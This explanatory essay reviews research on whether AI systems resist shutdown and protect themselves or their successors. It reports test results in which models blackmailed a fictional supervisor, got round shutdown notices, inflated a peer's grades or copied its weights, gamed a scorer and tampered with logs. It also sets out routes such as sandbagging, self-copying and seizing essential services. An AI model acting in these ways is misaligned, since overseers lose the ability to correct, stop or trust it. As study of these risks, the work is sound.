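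Suppose people might stop the agent after two or five moves, and that tampering with the off-switch makes the longer game more likely but costs one coin. However long the game lasts, the agent gets one coin fewer if it tampers. An agent that compares only games of the same length therefore has a reason not to tamper.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues reported tests of this idea in 2026. According to Thorstad, they used reinforcement learning to train agents in gridworlds, small worlds of squares in which an agent moves around collecting coins and can press a button to make the game last longer. The training method, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories, encourages an agent to choose at random among the available lengths. The researchers scored each agent on two measures:

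- Neutrality is highest when the agent is equally likely to choose each length. With two lengths, it is 1 for an even split, about 0.47 for a 90–10 split, and 0 if the agent always chooses the same one.
- Usefulness compares the coins the agent collects with the most it could have collected in a game of that length.

The trained agents came close to the best possible score on both. This shows that reinforcement learning can produce the intended behaviour in a simple world, where researchers can specify the possible lengths and the value of everything in advance. The result is weaker evidence about an agent working in an office or on the internet.

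Thorstad objects that this design makes agents perform worse. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in the short game and 100 in the long one. An ordinary agent presses the button and gets 100, while a perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 50.5. Both score perfectly for usefulness, because the measure never compares a short game with a long one. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues know their measure differs from ordinary usefulness.

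He also points out that the number of coins lost has no upper limit, since the long game could contain any number of them. The loss is always less than half of what an ordinary agent would collect when there are two game lengths, but with ten lengths it could approach 90% if nearly all the coins were in the longest game.

Some of this lost performance is intended, because the button in these games postpones the agent's own shutdown, and developers may not want an agent to do that without permission. The neutral agent still postpones shutdown half the time when it can choose the length of the game, so it doesn't fully solve that problem.

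Thorstad is right, though, that people often benefit when an agent keeps running. If a breakdown counted as the end of its life, a neutral delivery robot might take too little care to charge its battery or stay out of the canal. This carelessness would do little harm in an agent that works in sessions whose length people set, but much more in one that has to keep itself running for months.

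## Do today's AI systems try to avoid being shut down?

Some of today's AI systems avoid shutdown in tests, usually when it would stop them from finishing a task and nobody has made clear whether finishing the task or allowing the shutdown matters more. In the most closely studied test, clear instructions stop nearly all of the resistance. Other results are harder to explain, such as models blackmailing a fictional supervisor who planned to shut them down, and models protecting other AI models without being asked. No experiment has shown that a model has a lasting aim to survive, but most could not have distinguished such an aim from other causes of the same behavior.

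Shutdown resistance means acting to prevent or delay one's own shutdown, whatever the motive. Researchers disagree much more about the motive than about the behaviour.

### Maths problems and a shutdown notice

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen leading models to solve a series of maths problems, using a command to fetch each new problem. Partway through, each model received a notice that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it got round the shutdown and answered later problems. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

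Nobody had told the models to allow the shutdown in those runs. When the researchers added an instruction to comply, GPT-5 stopped resisting and o3 resisted in only 2% of runs, but Grok 4 still resisted in 72%. When they told Grok 4 to shut down even if this interfered with its task, it still resisted in 67% of runs. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

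Thorstad finds this weak evidence that future AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, because the task involved no serious harm, one study of one task can't support broad conclusions, and most of the resistance came from Grok 4. The point about Grok 4 is fair only for the runs that included an instruction to comply. Without that instruction, the three most capable models all resisted most of the time.

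Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda looked for the cause in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They built a similar test, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the reasoning that the model wrote before acting. They then changed the instructions and ran the test 1,000 times with each version:

| What the researchers told Gemini 2.5 Pro | Runs in which it complied at once |
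| --- | --- |
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7% |
| A shutdown notice may appear, and it must comply | 84% |
| Complying takes precedence over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace it after it is wiped | 100% |
| To shut down only after it had handed in its answers | 100% |

Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted any action other than immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts by Gemini to save its work or hand in its answers early, so the 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that Gemini sabotaged the other 93% of runs. The version that reached 100% also explained how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes stopped acting altogether, believing that this was how to accept shutdown.

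OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown in 500 runs with the clarified instructions, even when the researchers said a newer model would replace them. Even with no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.3%, which would matter for an agent that millions of people use.

Whenever Gemini failed to comply, its reasoning referred to the need to finish the task or to avoid losing progress. The reasoning also often raised the possibility of a trick. Without advance warning, 33% of the failures included doubts about whether the notice was part of the real challenge. With the warning, there were far fewer failures, but 89% of them included that suspicion. One of the researchers later compared Gemini's situation to an escape room where a voice announces that taking the key will end the game early. Most players would assume they had to find a way to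 take the key anyway.

A reader in the online discussion of *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* doubted that the earlier instructions were so ambiguous. The reader argued that if someone tells you to take a maths quiz, and to let go of your pen if anyone comes to take it, you don't hide the pen. This is a good objection, because the plain warning seems clear enough to a person and Gemini still failed to comply at once in 16% of runs.

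The follow-up also doesn't explain Grok 4's behavior, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda did not test that model. In their own version of the test, they found Palisade's clarified instructions less effective than the ones they wrote. The result therefore depends on exact wording, which is a practical problem for people who write instructions for agents and can't test every phrasing.

The two groups disagree less than it may seem. Palisade's researchers also think the resistance comes largely from something like a drive to complete the task, and they never claimed the models had a general wish to survive.

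Another reader in the same discussion argued that this is exactly what people have worried about. A model that gets round a shutdown to finish its maths is following the logic of Russell's coffee robot. On this view, the clear instruction outweighs that logic but doesn't remove it, and nobody can write an instruction against every harmful shortcut an AI might find. A defender of the follow-up replied that the source of the goal matters, because if a model takes its goal from the prompt, people can put a rule about shutdown there too. A model that carried its own goal from one task to the next would be much more dangerous.

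Both points seem right. The maths test is decent evidence that models can reason like the coffee robot, and it gives some idea of how strong that reasoning is, since a few sentences were enough to override it in Gemini, o3 and o4-mini.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic published its best-known experiment alongside the system card for Claude 4, the safety report that accompanies a new model. As Thorstad describes it, Claude worked out from fictional emails that a supervisor was going to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that the same supervisor was having an affair. Claude threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

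Anthropic then tested 16 models from several companies in scenarios of this kind, according to Rogelberg's *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* (2026). Some blackmailed officials or leaked sensitive information to competitors, despite explicit instructions not to. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to do such things.

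An unfinished task can't easily explain all of this. Anthropic also ran a version in which the model had no explicit goal and was being replaced only because the new model, which had the same priorities, performed better. Most models still resorted to blackmail, even though the company's work would have continued without interruption.

In their written reasoning, some models hardly considered the replacement and argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad. Others questioned whether the new model really had the same priorities, or cited the affair as a reason to distrust the supervisor. Some asserted that self-preservation was critical. Anthropic suspected that the behaviour came from a combination of a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests, and suspicion of the set-up, but could not tell how much each contributed.

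The set-up itself may cause the blackmail. The emails contain a threat, a secret and a deadline, so a language model trained on thousands of thrillers might continue the plot. But Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, and in only 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test.

This counts against the idea that models use blackmail only because they recognise a story and play along. It also suggests that safety tests in general may be misleading, since a model that behaves well when it notices a test might behave worse in real use. However, nobody assigned the beliefs at random, so something else about a run, such as how carefully the model reasoned, might have influenced both what it said about the situation and what it did.

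A later study from Google DeepMind suggests another cause. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the researchers found in March that earlier results on blackmail and similar behaviour came largely from prompts that stressed the importance of the model's goal. Without such language, which businesses almost never use in their prompts, the risk fell to almost nothing. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's version without an explicit goal. The two studies may have used different models or scenarios, and developers had also had most of a year to train against behaviour that had made headlines.

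Anthropic wrote that it knew of no case of agentic misalignment, its name for this kind of behaviour, in real-world use of its own or anyone else's models. Rogelberg cites a broader count from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The centre found 698 transcripts in which an AI system acted against the user's intentions or behaved deceptively, out of 180,000 transcripts of people using AI between October 2025 and March 2026. That 0.4% or so covers misbehaviour of every kind, so the number of cases involving shutdown must be smaller and could be zero.

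### One decision, two roles

A developer can train a model to deny that it wants to survive, so asking it directly is not a reliable test. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, looked for inconsistent answers instead. They showed a model the test scores of two AI systems and asked whether the newer one, which always scored slightly better on average, should replace the older. They asked twice with the same scores, first telling the model it was the system already in use and then telling it that it was the proposed replacement.

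A consistent model should give the same recommendation in both roles. The self-preservation rate is the share of cases in which the model recommends keeping the old system when it plays the old system, and switching to the new one when it plays the new one. Across 1,000 scenarios, 13 of the 23 models had a rate above 40%. The results for some well-known models were:

| Model | Self-preservation rate |
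| --- | --- |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 77.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.4% |
| GPT-5.1 Chat | 20.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5% |

Even the lower rates don't look like noise. A model that answered by tossing a coin would score 25%, but it would also recommend against itself in both roles 25% of the time, and Migliarini and colleagues report that this hardly ever happened. The models leaned towards whichever system they were playing. When they played the old system, they often brought up switching costs or risks that the scenario hadn't mentioned, but when they played the new one, they dismissed the same costs and called the small improvement a critical advantage.

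The bias was strongest when the two systems were nearly equal. Describing the new system as a continuation of the old one weakened the bias, while presenting the two as competitors strengthened it. The bias persisted even when keeping the old system created an explicit security risk.

But a model that argues for whichever side it represents, as a lawyer does, would get the maximum score without valuing its survival. When it plays the replacement, it isn't running yet, so its argument for being installed is closer to self-promotion than to self-preservation.

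The effect of reasoning also suggests that the models weren't calculating how to survive. If they had worked out that staying in use would serve their goals, more reasoning should have strengthened the bias, but the bias weakened. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was 69.8% at its lowest reasoning setting and 37.9% at its highest, and the rate for the small Chinese model Qwen3-8B fell from 85.6% to 41.6% with reasoning turned on. The extra reasoning seems to have helped these models identify their role as irrelevant to the decision.

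General ability made little difference to the self-preservation rate. GPT-5.2 did slightly better than GPT-5.1 on a test of difficult science questions, but its rate was three times as high. OpenAI's other changes between the two versions apparently mattered more than the gain in ability.

### Models that protect other models

In *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), Yujin Potter and colleagues tested whether a model would protect another AI. They gave models routine jobs at a fictional AI company, such as grading another model's work or managing the files on a server. Doing the job honestly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. The researchers never asked the models to prevent this, and the models only learned about their past dealings with the other model, for instance from a company document.

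All eight models that Potter and colleagues tested protected another model to some extent. They inflated its grades, disabled the shutdown mechanism, or copied its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to another server. They protected even a model that had been uncooperative, though they did so more often for one that had been helpful. Some behaved correctly only when they thought people were watching. Kahn reports that Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a friendly peer in 99.7% of runs, but this is one of the highest figures in the study, and many are much lower.

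Claude Haiku 4.5 usually objected openly instead of acting in secret. It refused tasks that would lead to another model's shutdown, called the tasks unethical, and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An open refusal still interferes with human control, but people can see it and give the job to someone else.

Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown mechanism in 31% of runs when another model was present, but in only 1% when it was alone. If it had a strong aim of its own to survive, it should have resisted much more often when alone. In some of the written reasoning, models treated their own survival as important for the other model's sake. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, reasoned that its peer would "lose its partner".

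Dawn Song, who led the research, told Kahn that her team did not know why the models did this. Possible explanations included role-playing, patterns in the training data, safety training that made the models too reluctant to cause harm, and a genuine motive to preserve.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, tested five of the original study's models and found effects in the same direction in most scenarios, although their size varied. Results for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original by more than 20 percentage points, and the original team couldn't reproduce their own figures when they tested it again. Google may have changed the model in the meantime.

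The replication then replaced the other AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a bad grade. The four models tested protected the human about as much as they had protected the AI. A general reluctance to harm a colleague therefore probably explains the behaviour better than loyalty among machines does, and people train models to have something like that reluctance.

Misunderstood instructions probably don't explain this behaviour. In 99% of the misbehaving runs by the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the reasoning included both a mention of the conflict with the instructions and a reason for going ahead. Another AI model sorted these transcripts, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but the contrast with Gemini's confusion in the maths test is clear.

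More capable models did not consistently protect their peers more. Within the Qwen3.5 family, smaller models generally protected peers more than larger ones did. More reasoning made the behaviour more common in Gemini 3 Flash but less common in Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2. These results give little support to the idea that this kind of self-protection grows steadily with intelligence, though all these models are well below the superior AI in the self-defence claim.

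### Can training text put self-preservation into a model?

Training can easily make a model argue for its own survival. De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on answers that treated its continued operation as worth preserving. In one training example, the model is asked whether it is alive and replies that it is not alive biologically, but that shutting it down would mean losing unfinished work and what it had learned about its users.

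They then tested it in 36 new scenarios involving shutdown, replacement and similar events, in which another AI talked to it for up to eight turns. A third AI scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preservation. Of the training answers, those that gave explicit first-person reasons for continuing had the strongest effect. In one conversation, the trained model worked at a university help desk during a change of systems. The user asked several times for a short note about an incident, and the model kept recommending that it remain available. That conversation scored 8, but the model neither refused the request nor deceived anyone.

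A model can learn to resist shutdown from training text that doesn't mention survival. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. The search produced 6,575 such datasets for eight behaviours, including resisting shutdown. When machine-learning researchers looked at a sample of the datasets and tried to predict a behaviour each would cause, they were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This makes it plausible that a company could instil shutdown resistance by accident, but it doesn't show how often that happens, because the search was designed to find such data.

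Kahn points out that in Anthropic's constitution for Claude, the document it trains the model to follow, the company says it will try to preserve the weights of models it no longer sells. The constitution doesn't tell Claude to protect itself or other models, but Claude might still learn from it that deleting a model is a serious matter.

A model's answers about shutdown can also depend on trivial details. Davaripour (2026), in *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B*, had a very small model choose between stopping and continuing to run in simulated scenarios, and warned that a choice to continue does not imply a motive or desire. He adjusted the model's internal activity to steer it towards accepting shutdown. In the final test, which used new scenarios, this changed the model's answer in only two cases, and in each case only when the two options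 appeared in one particular order. If the order of the options can affect the result, a single answer is weak evidence of how a model responds to shutdown.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Nearly all of this evidence comes from fictional situations in which nobody could get hurt, but the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was real. According to Chan and colleagues, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to complete tests of hacking ability in isolation from one another. The agents instead communicated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, obtained private information from Hugging Face, and tried to tamper with the records of their own behaviour.

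Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened, for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), writes in a summary with the same title that the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scorer, the program that marked their answers, to accept the cheating.

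According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 agents took part in the attack, and METR concluded that its main purpose was to find out how the scorer worked. The agents were trying to get a good result on a test. Tampering with records is consistent with trying to avoid punishment or shutdown, but also with the simpler explanation that they had to hide the cheating for it to count.

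noze reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed, so investigators can't take the agents' records at face value as evidence of motive. But the agents directed their effort at the scorer for days, and the accounts of the investigation describe no comparable effort by the agents to keep running.

The incident is still relevant to shutdown. These agents ignored the limits of their task and broke into another company's computers because doing so might raise their score. Agents like that might also interfere with an off-switch if it would keep them from getting a good score, as several models did in Palisade's much milder test.

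### Task, confusion, role or survival?

The best explanation for both the maths test and the Hugging Face case is that the AI was trying to finish its task. In the maths test, models stopped resisting when the shutdown came after the work was done, as this explanation predicts. It can't explain why some models protected their peers, because that usually meant doing the assigned job badly.

Ambiguous instructions help to explain why the rates in the maths test varied so much. Models had two conflicting instructions, and they shut down more often when it was clearer which one took priority. Yet Grok 4 resisted in two-thirds of runs even after the researchers told it to shut down at the expense of its task. It either didn't understand a fairly plain sentence or gave it too little weight, which would be more worrying.

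Role-play fits the role-swap results best and probably contributed to the blackmail. Anthropic reduced blackmail by training Claude on safety principles and stories about well-behaved AI, which also suggests that role-play was involved. This explanation is hard to test because almost anything a model does in a fictional scenario could be a performance. Even if an agent is only acting out a story about a rebellious machine, with access to real email it can do the same damage as one that actually intends to rebel.

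A stable aim to survive has the least support. A model with that aim should resist shutdown even when its task is finished, when its instructions are clear or when no other model is around. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time when its task was finished. It also complied every time when its instructions were clear, even when researchers told it that it would be wiped and replaced. Gemini 3 Pro almost never resisted when no other model was around. The strongest evidence for a survival aim is that some models resorted to blackmail even though they had no explicit goal to protect. All of these results are compatible with a mild preference for staying on that clear instructions usually outweigh, and Google DeepMind's researchers don't rule one out. Tests also can't rule out a stronger aim in a model that recognises it is being tested and behaves accordingly.

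## Would an AI that protects itself want to build its successor?

An AI that protects itself would want to build its successor only if the successor preserved whatever the AI was protecting. An AI that cared only about its goals should welcome a more capable system that shared them, but an AI that wanted to keep running might see the same system as its replacement. The singularity claim and the self-defence claim can therefore conflict, because an intelligence explosion requires each system to help make a better one. Chalmers suggested that machines might decline to build successors. Today's models help to build theirs when people tell them to.

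### The AI's own control problem

Most writers on the intelligence explosion assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Max Tegmark writes that such an AI would also try to keep its present goals. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he asks whether you would accept a brain implant that raised your IQ if you knew it would make you want to kill your loved ones.

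*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI's wish to keep its goals could stop it from improving itself at all. Salib, a law professor, starts from the orthogonality thesis, the instrumental convergence thesis and the difficulty of giving an AI exactly the goals its builders intend. He points out that all three still apply when the builder is an AI.

Suppose a paperclip-making AI, AI1, builds a more capable AI, AI2. If AI1 tells AI2 to collect steel, AI2 may dismantle the computers AI1 runs on. AI1 could instead give AI2 a copy of its own objective, but if that objective rewards each system only for the paperclips it makes itself, the two will compete for metal and AI2 will probably win.

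AI1 might then give both systems the same objective, so that each benefits when the other succeeds. Salib thinks this could fail too, because a trained system may not care about the objective its trainers used. For example, AI1 might have learned to make paperclips by bending metal and come to value bending for its own sake. AI2 might find that casting paperclips is more efficient and come to value casting instead. AI1 would consider this a disaster, even though more paperclips would be made.

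Salib cites a real example of this kind of mistake. Researchers trained an AI to open locked chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had learned to value the keys themselves. An AI that wanted to pass on goals like this one would first have to find them among the billions of numbers in its own network, which nobody yet knows how to do.

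Making exact copies seems safer, because a copy has the same goals. Salib replies that a goal such as "maximise the metal that AI1 bends" would turn every copy into a competitor. He expects such goals to be common, because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. This part of his argument is less convincing, because a programming agent that developers reward for passing tests might come to care that the tests pass, whoever writes the code. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face also worked together for days, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately.

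The economist Joshua Gans made an earlier version of the argument. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017), a paperclip AI refuses to switch on an AI that specialises in accumulating power, because that AI could take its resources. It still uses research AIs, which can't take anything from it. Salib objects that Gans's model assumes an AI can improve itself only by building such specialists and can't solve the problem of controlling them.

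### Would progress stop near human level?

Salib predicts that AI progress will plateau for a time around human level, at least if the AIs can influence it. He thinks an AI will probably gain three abilities in this order: recognising the risk from a more capable successor, building one, and giving it the right goals. Ordinary people can understand the risk, only a few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved the problem of giving an AI the right goals. An AI with only the first two abilities would wait to build a successor, which would give people time to solve that problem first.

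If passing on goals proved easier than building a better AI, there would be no pause. Salib finds even this fairly reassuring, since people would probably solve such an easy problem soon too. But an AI would use the solution to preserve its own goals, which might not be ours, and a developer in a hurry might not use it at all.

There was no sign of the predicted pause by November 2026. Salib found that GPT-4 could already explain why a more capable AI might threaten a less capable one, and GPT-4's far more capable successors do a growing share of the research at AI companies. This shows that a system can describe the danger without refusing to do the research. It doesn't refute Salib, because his argument is about systems that pursue their own goals, and he warns separately about people using narrow AI tools to improve AI.

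### What would the AI be preserving?

"Self-preservation" could refer to several things, and each would give an AI a different attitude to its successor:

- **The running process.** The AI ends when this process stops, even if an identical one takes over. It could build a successor to work alongside it, but not one that would replace it.
- **The stored weights.** The AI could accept shutdown as long as the file survived. It could also build a separate successor, but it would resist further training, because training changes the weights.
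- **The character.** The AI could accept new weights if the resulting system had the same dispositions, such as honesty or caution.
- **The goals.** Everything else is expendable. A more capable successor with the same goals would be better than survival, because it would achieve more.

Salib accepts the last point in a footnote, writing that an AI might gladly let a perfectly aligned successor replace it. His argument therefore depends on goals being hard to pass on, and most of it no longer applies if an AI can pass them on reliably.

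Models' choices can follow this pattern, as Hao and Ho (2026) found in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*. They trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what the model's "I" refers to, using 1,200 dialogues for each of five answers. The dialogues explained what the self was and when it would end, but expressed no wish to survive. Hao and Ho then told each model that a maintainer proposed to shut it down, delete its weights and give its work to another system. The models approved this at the following rates:

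| What "I" refers to | Replacement is identical | Replacement is unrelated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No special training | 47% | 58% |
| The running process | 11% | 5% |
| The weights | 74% | 18% |
| The model family | 74% | 28% |
| The preferences | 84% | 13% |
| The goals | 95% | 52% |

Models that identified with their running process rejected nearly every replacement. Models trained to identify with their goals almost always accepted an identical replacement. They also accepted an unrelated one about half the time, perhaps because the scenario didn't say whether some other system would still pursue their goal.

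The models were answering hypothetical multiple-choice questions and could not act on their choices. Their answers show that training can change what a model tries to preserve, but they don't show what companies' models try to preserve without such training. The role-swap test, in which models were more willing to accept a replacement described as a continuation of themselves, fits the same pattern. Anthropic's blackmail test fits less well, because most models still resorted to blackmail when their replacement had the same priorities.

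### Reasons to build one anyway

An AI might accept the risk of a successor with different goals because the possible gain was large enough. Suppose a successor would achieve *g* times as much as AI1 if it shared AI1's goals, and nothing AI1 values if it didn't. Let *q* be the chance that it shares them, and *p* the chance that somebody else will replace AI1 with a system that has different goals if AI1 does nothing. Building the successor is the better choice, on average, if:

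qg > 1 − p

The table shows how confident AI1 would have to be that its successor shared its goals:

| What the successor would achieve | Confidence needed if *p* = 0 | Confidence needed if *p* = 60% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4% more | 96% | 38% |
| Twice as much | 50% | 20% |
| 1,000 times as much | 0.1% | 0.04% |

An AI with a modest goal, such as keeping an office supplied with coffee, would gain little from building a successor and have good reason to refuse. An AI that wanted as many paperclips as possible might build one despite terrible odds. Salib's argument is therefore strongest for AIs with limited goals and weakest for the maximisers people usually worry about.

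The AI could also reduce the risk by improving itself in small steps, checking its goals after each one and keeping a backup. Salib replied to this suggestion in an online discussion of his paper, writing that if a step did change the AI's goals, the changed AI would want to keep the new ones rather than restore the backup. Small errors can also accumulate. If each change had a 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, there would be only a 37% chance that they survived a hundred changes. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) similarly finds, through mathematical analysis, that an agent that optimises imperfectly can drift from its original goals exponentially fast as it modifies itself, while an agent that only has incomplete knowledge does not.

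A more careful AI would experiment only on copies of itself and leave the original in charge. That answers Salib's point about the backup, because the unchanged original would decide whether to keep each change. But a copy with different goals might notice that it was being tested and behave well until the original trusted it. People have the same problem when they test AI.

Some improvements carry much less risk. An AI that ran on faster chips would keep the same weights. Salib accepts that this would be relatively safe, but he thinks people might notice if the AI had to build a chip factory. He also thinks a mind running at enormous speed might develop new priorities.

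Competition could make an AI build a successor it would rather not have. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes the same problem among human developers. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, some participants called the race between developers a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which everyone would be better off if nobody started recursive self-improvement, but each developer does better by starting it. Other participants rejected the comparison. Salib suggests that the race might instead be a stag hunt, in which each side would hold back if it could trust the others to do the same.

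Salib thinks AIs might manage this better than people do, because there would be few of them at first, they could show each other their code, and an exact copy could predict what its counterpart would do. But if sharing code let AIs read each other's intentions well enough to make such a deal, they could probably also check whether a successor shared their goals, and would have less reason to fear building one. Salib acknowledges that reading another AI's code might be hard.

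He also considers whether AIs would try to stop people from building better systems. The AIs might corrupt researchers' data or add bugs to their code, partly because people tend to stop running old models once they have better ones. An AI that did this would be protecting itself by delaying the singularity.

For now, AI builds other models when people tell it to. Conitzer asked a model to train the largest language model it could from scratch, and it did so after a single prompt. When he asked it to improve the result, it tried and evaluated various changes. This was a weak test of self-preservation, because the new model was far weaker than the one that trained it and posed no threat to it. The work that models already do on their successors at AI companies is a better test. A reluctant AI could do this work badly on purpose, but its developers could then give the job to another model.

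### Passing on the wrong goals

An AI that helps build its successor could also try to give it the wrong goals. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors, and that people who do less of the research may lose the expertise to notice. An AI that writes training data, grades answers and edits the training code would have many opportunities to do this. Reviewing the data might not be enough to catch the problem, since even ordinary-looking datasets can make a model resist shutdown.

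Hao and Ho tested what goals and loyalties models would give a successor. They told each model that it had developed a more capable successor and would retire once the successor was in use. The model could make the successor follow the human operator, train it as a continuation of itself, or make it put the old model's instructions ahead of the operator's. Models without the special training chose the operator 96% of the time. Those that identified with their goals chose the operator 46% of the time and a continuation of themselves 44% of the time. The results were similar for models that identified with their preferences or their model family.

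In another scenario, the models could decide which idea of the self would dominate the successor's training data. The specially trained models favoured their own idea in 67% to 88% of answers. Even the models without special training gave a successor their own preferences 98% of the time when the only other option was to give it different ones. That last result is hard to interpret because they couldn't leave the decision to the operator.

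A misaligned AI would find it as hard as Salib suggests to give a successor exactly its own goals. It could much more easily sabotage people's attempts to give the successor good goals, since it would only have to make those attempts fail. An AI that can't build a successor that shares its goals could therefore still produce one that people can't control.

Some researchers hope to avoid this by having AI do alignment research as well. Conitzer thinks fully automating this research is close to a contradiction in terms, because building the AI that does it would be the last alignment work people did. If they got that AI's goals wrong, it might pass the mistake on to every later generation of AI.

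### Which combinations make sense?

Self-preservation and self-improvement fit together best in an AI that cares about its goals and can pass them on to a successor. Such an AI would have a reason to build one successor after another, and to stop people from shutting down or retraining the whole line of systems. The singularity claim and the self-defence claim could then both be true of the same system.

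An AI that cared about its goals but couldn't pass them on would often have a reason to delay building a successor, and perhaps to hinder people who went ahead. An AI that wanted to protect its running process could still use more computers or build better tools, so it might contribute to a large acceleration in technological progress without building a replacement.

An AI with no interest in preserving anything could build whatever people asked for. A series of such systems could produce an intelligence explosion without any of them resisting shutdown. Today's models are probably closer to this kind of AI than to any of the other kinds. An AI that wants above all to keep its present weights but goes on retraining them is the only combination that makes no sense.

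## Could an AI defend itself successfully, and would that mean conflict with humans?

A far more capable AI might be able to defend itself, but wanting to survive doesn't give a system the means to do so, and today's models would probably fail. Self-protection wouldn't have to lead to violence. An AI and the people who could switch it off would usually both do better by making a deal than by fighting, as is usually true of countries. A deal is hardest to keep when one side is about to become much stronger, and an intelligence explosion could make an AI much stronger very quickly.

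### From arguing to taking control

The simplest way for an AI agent to try to avoid shutdown would be to argue against it or delay it, as several models have done in tests. This takes little ability, but people can ignore the argument and shut the system down anyway.

Concealment is harder. An AI could hide what it was doing, or pretend to be less capable than it was, so that nobody saw a reason to stop it. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute, which covers models released up to October 2025, says some models can deliberately do badly on a test when researchers tell them to. The Institute also searched more than 2,700 transcripts of its own tests for signs that models did this without being told. It found none, but the search might have missed a model whose transcript didn't reveal its reasons. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did try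 to tamper with their own records, though apparently for the sake of a test score.

An AI could also copy itself to computers that its developers don't control, so that switching off the original would not stop the copies. This would help an AI that was trying to preserve its goals or its weights, but not one that was trying to preserve only its running process.

In the most extreme case, an AI could gain so much money, influence or control over essential services that people could no longer stop it. It might not need force. If an AI ran a country's payment system and nobody remembered how to run the system without it, switching the AI off might do more damage than leaving it on.

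### Does intelligence bring power?

Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* that an AI could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world. He thought abilities such as strategy, hacking, social manipulation and inventing new technology could produce this lead, and that an AI that was very good at improving its own intelligence could acquire them.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare a conflict with a superintelligence to a game against the best chess program, which you can expect to lose even though you can't predict its moves. They also argue that an AI doesn't need a body, since it can pay or persuade people to do physical tasks for it.

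The chess comparison is right about prediction, but in chess both players start with the same pieces. The best chess program would lose to a decent club player if it started with only its king and pawns. An AI in a data centre also starts with very little beyond the access people have given it.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that intelligence and power are different things. Human brains have hardly changed in thousands of years, yet people have become vastly more powerful through technology, which can include AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore propose focusing on limiting the power of AI systems with methods that already protect other critical systems, such as restricted access, monitoring and automatic cut-offs.

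An AI also needs chips, electricity, cooling and repairs, and people provide nearly all of them. If it killed the people who run its power stations, it would soon stop working. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI would attack everyone in the near future. It is less reassuring about an AI that gained influence quietly, because the people who maintain a data centre would keep working as long as someone paid them, and robots might eventually replace them.

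The UK AI Security Institute found that larger models are better at changing people's political views in conversation, and that extra training for persuasion helps more than size does. The same techniques tended to make the models' claims less accurate. These results don't show that a model could persuade people not to shut it down, because changing someone's political opinion is probably much easier than persuading an engineer to break the rules to keep an AI running.

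Intelligence probably does bring power when people give an AI enough access to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach depends on people keeping the limits in place, but companies have a reason to loosen them, because an agent that keeps asking for permission gets less done. The Institute examined over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI agents to financial tools and found that, between December 2024 and July 2025, new ones increasingly let agents carry out transactions instead of only reading data. If people were already giving an AI this kind of access, it might not need to seize much power.

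### Can AI systems copy themselves?

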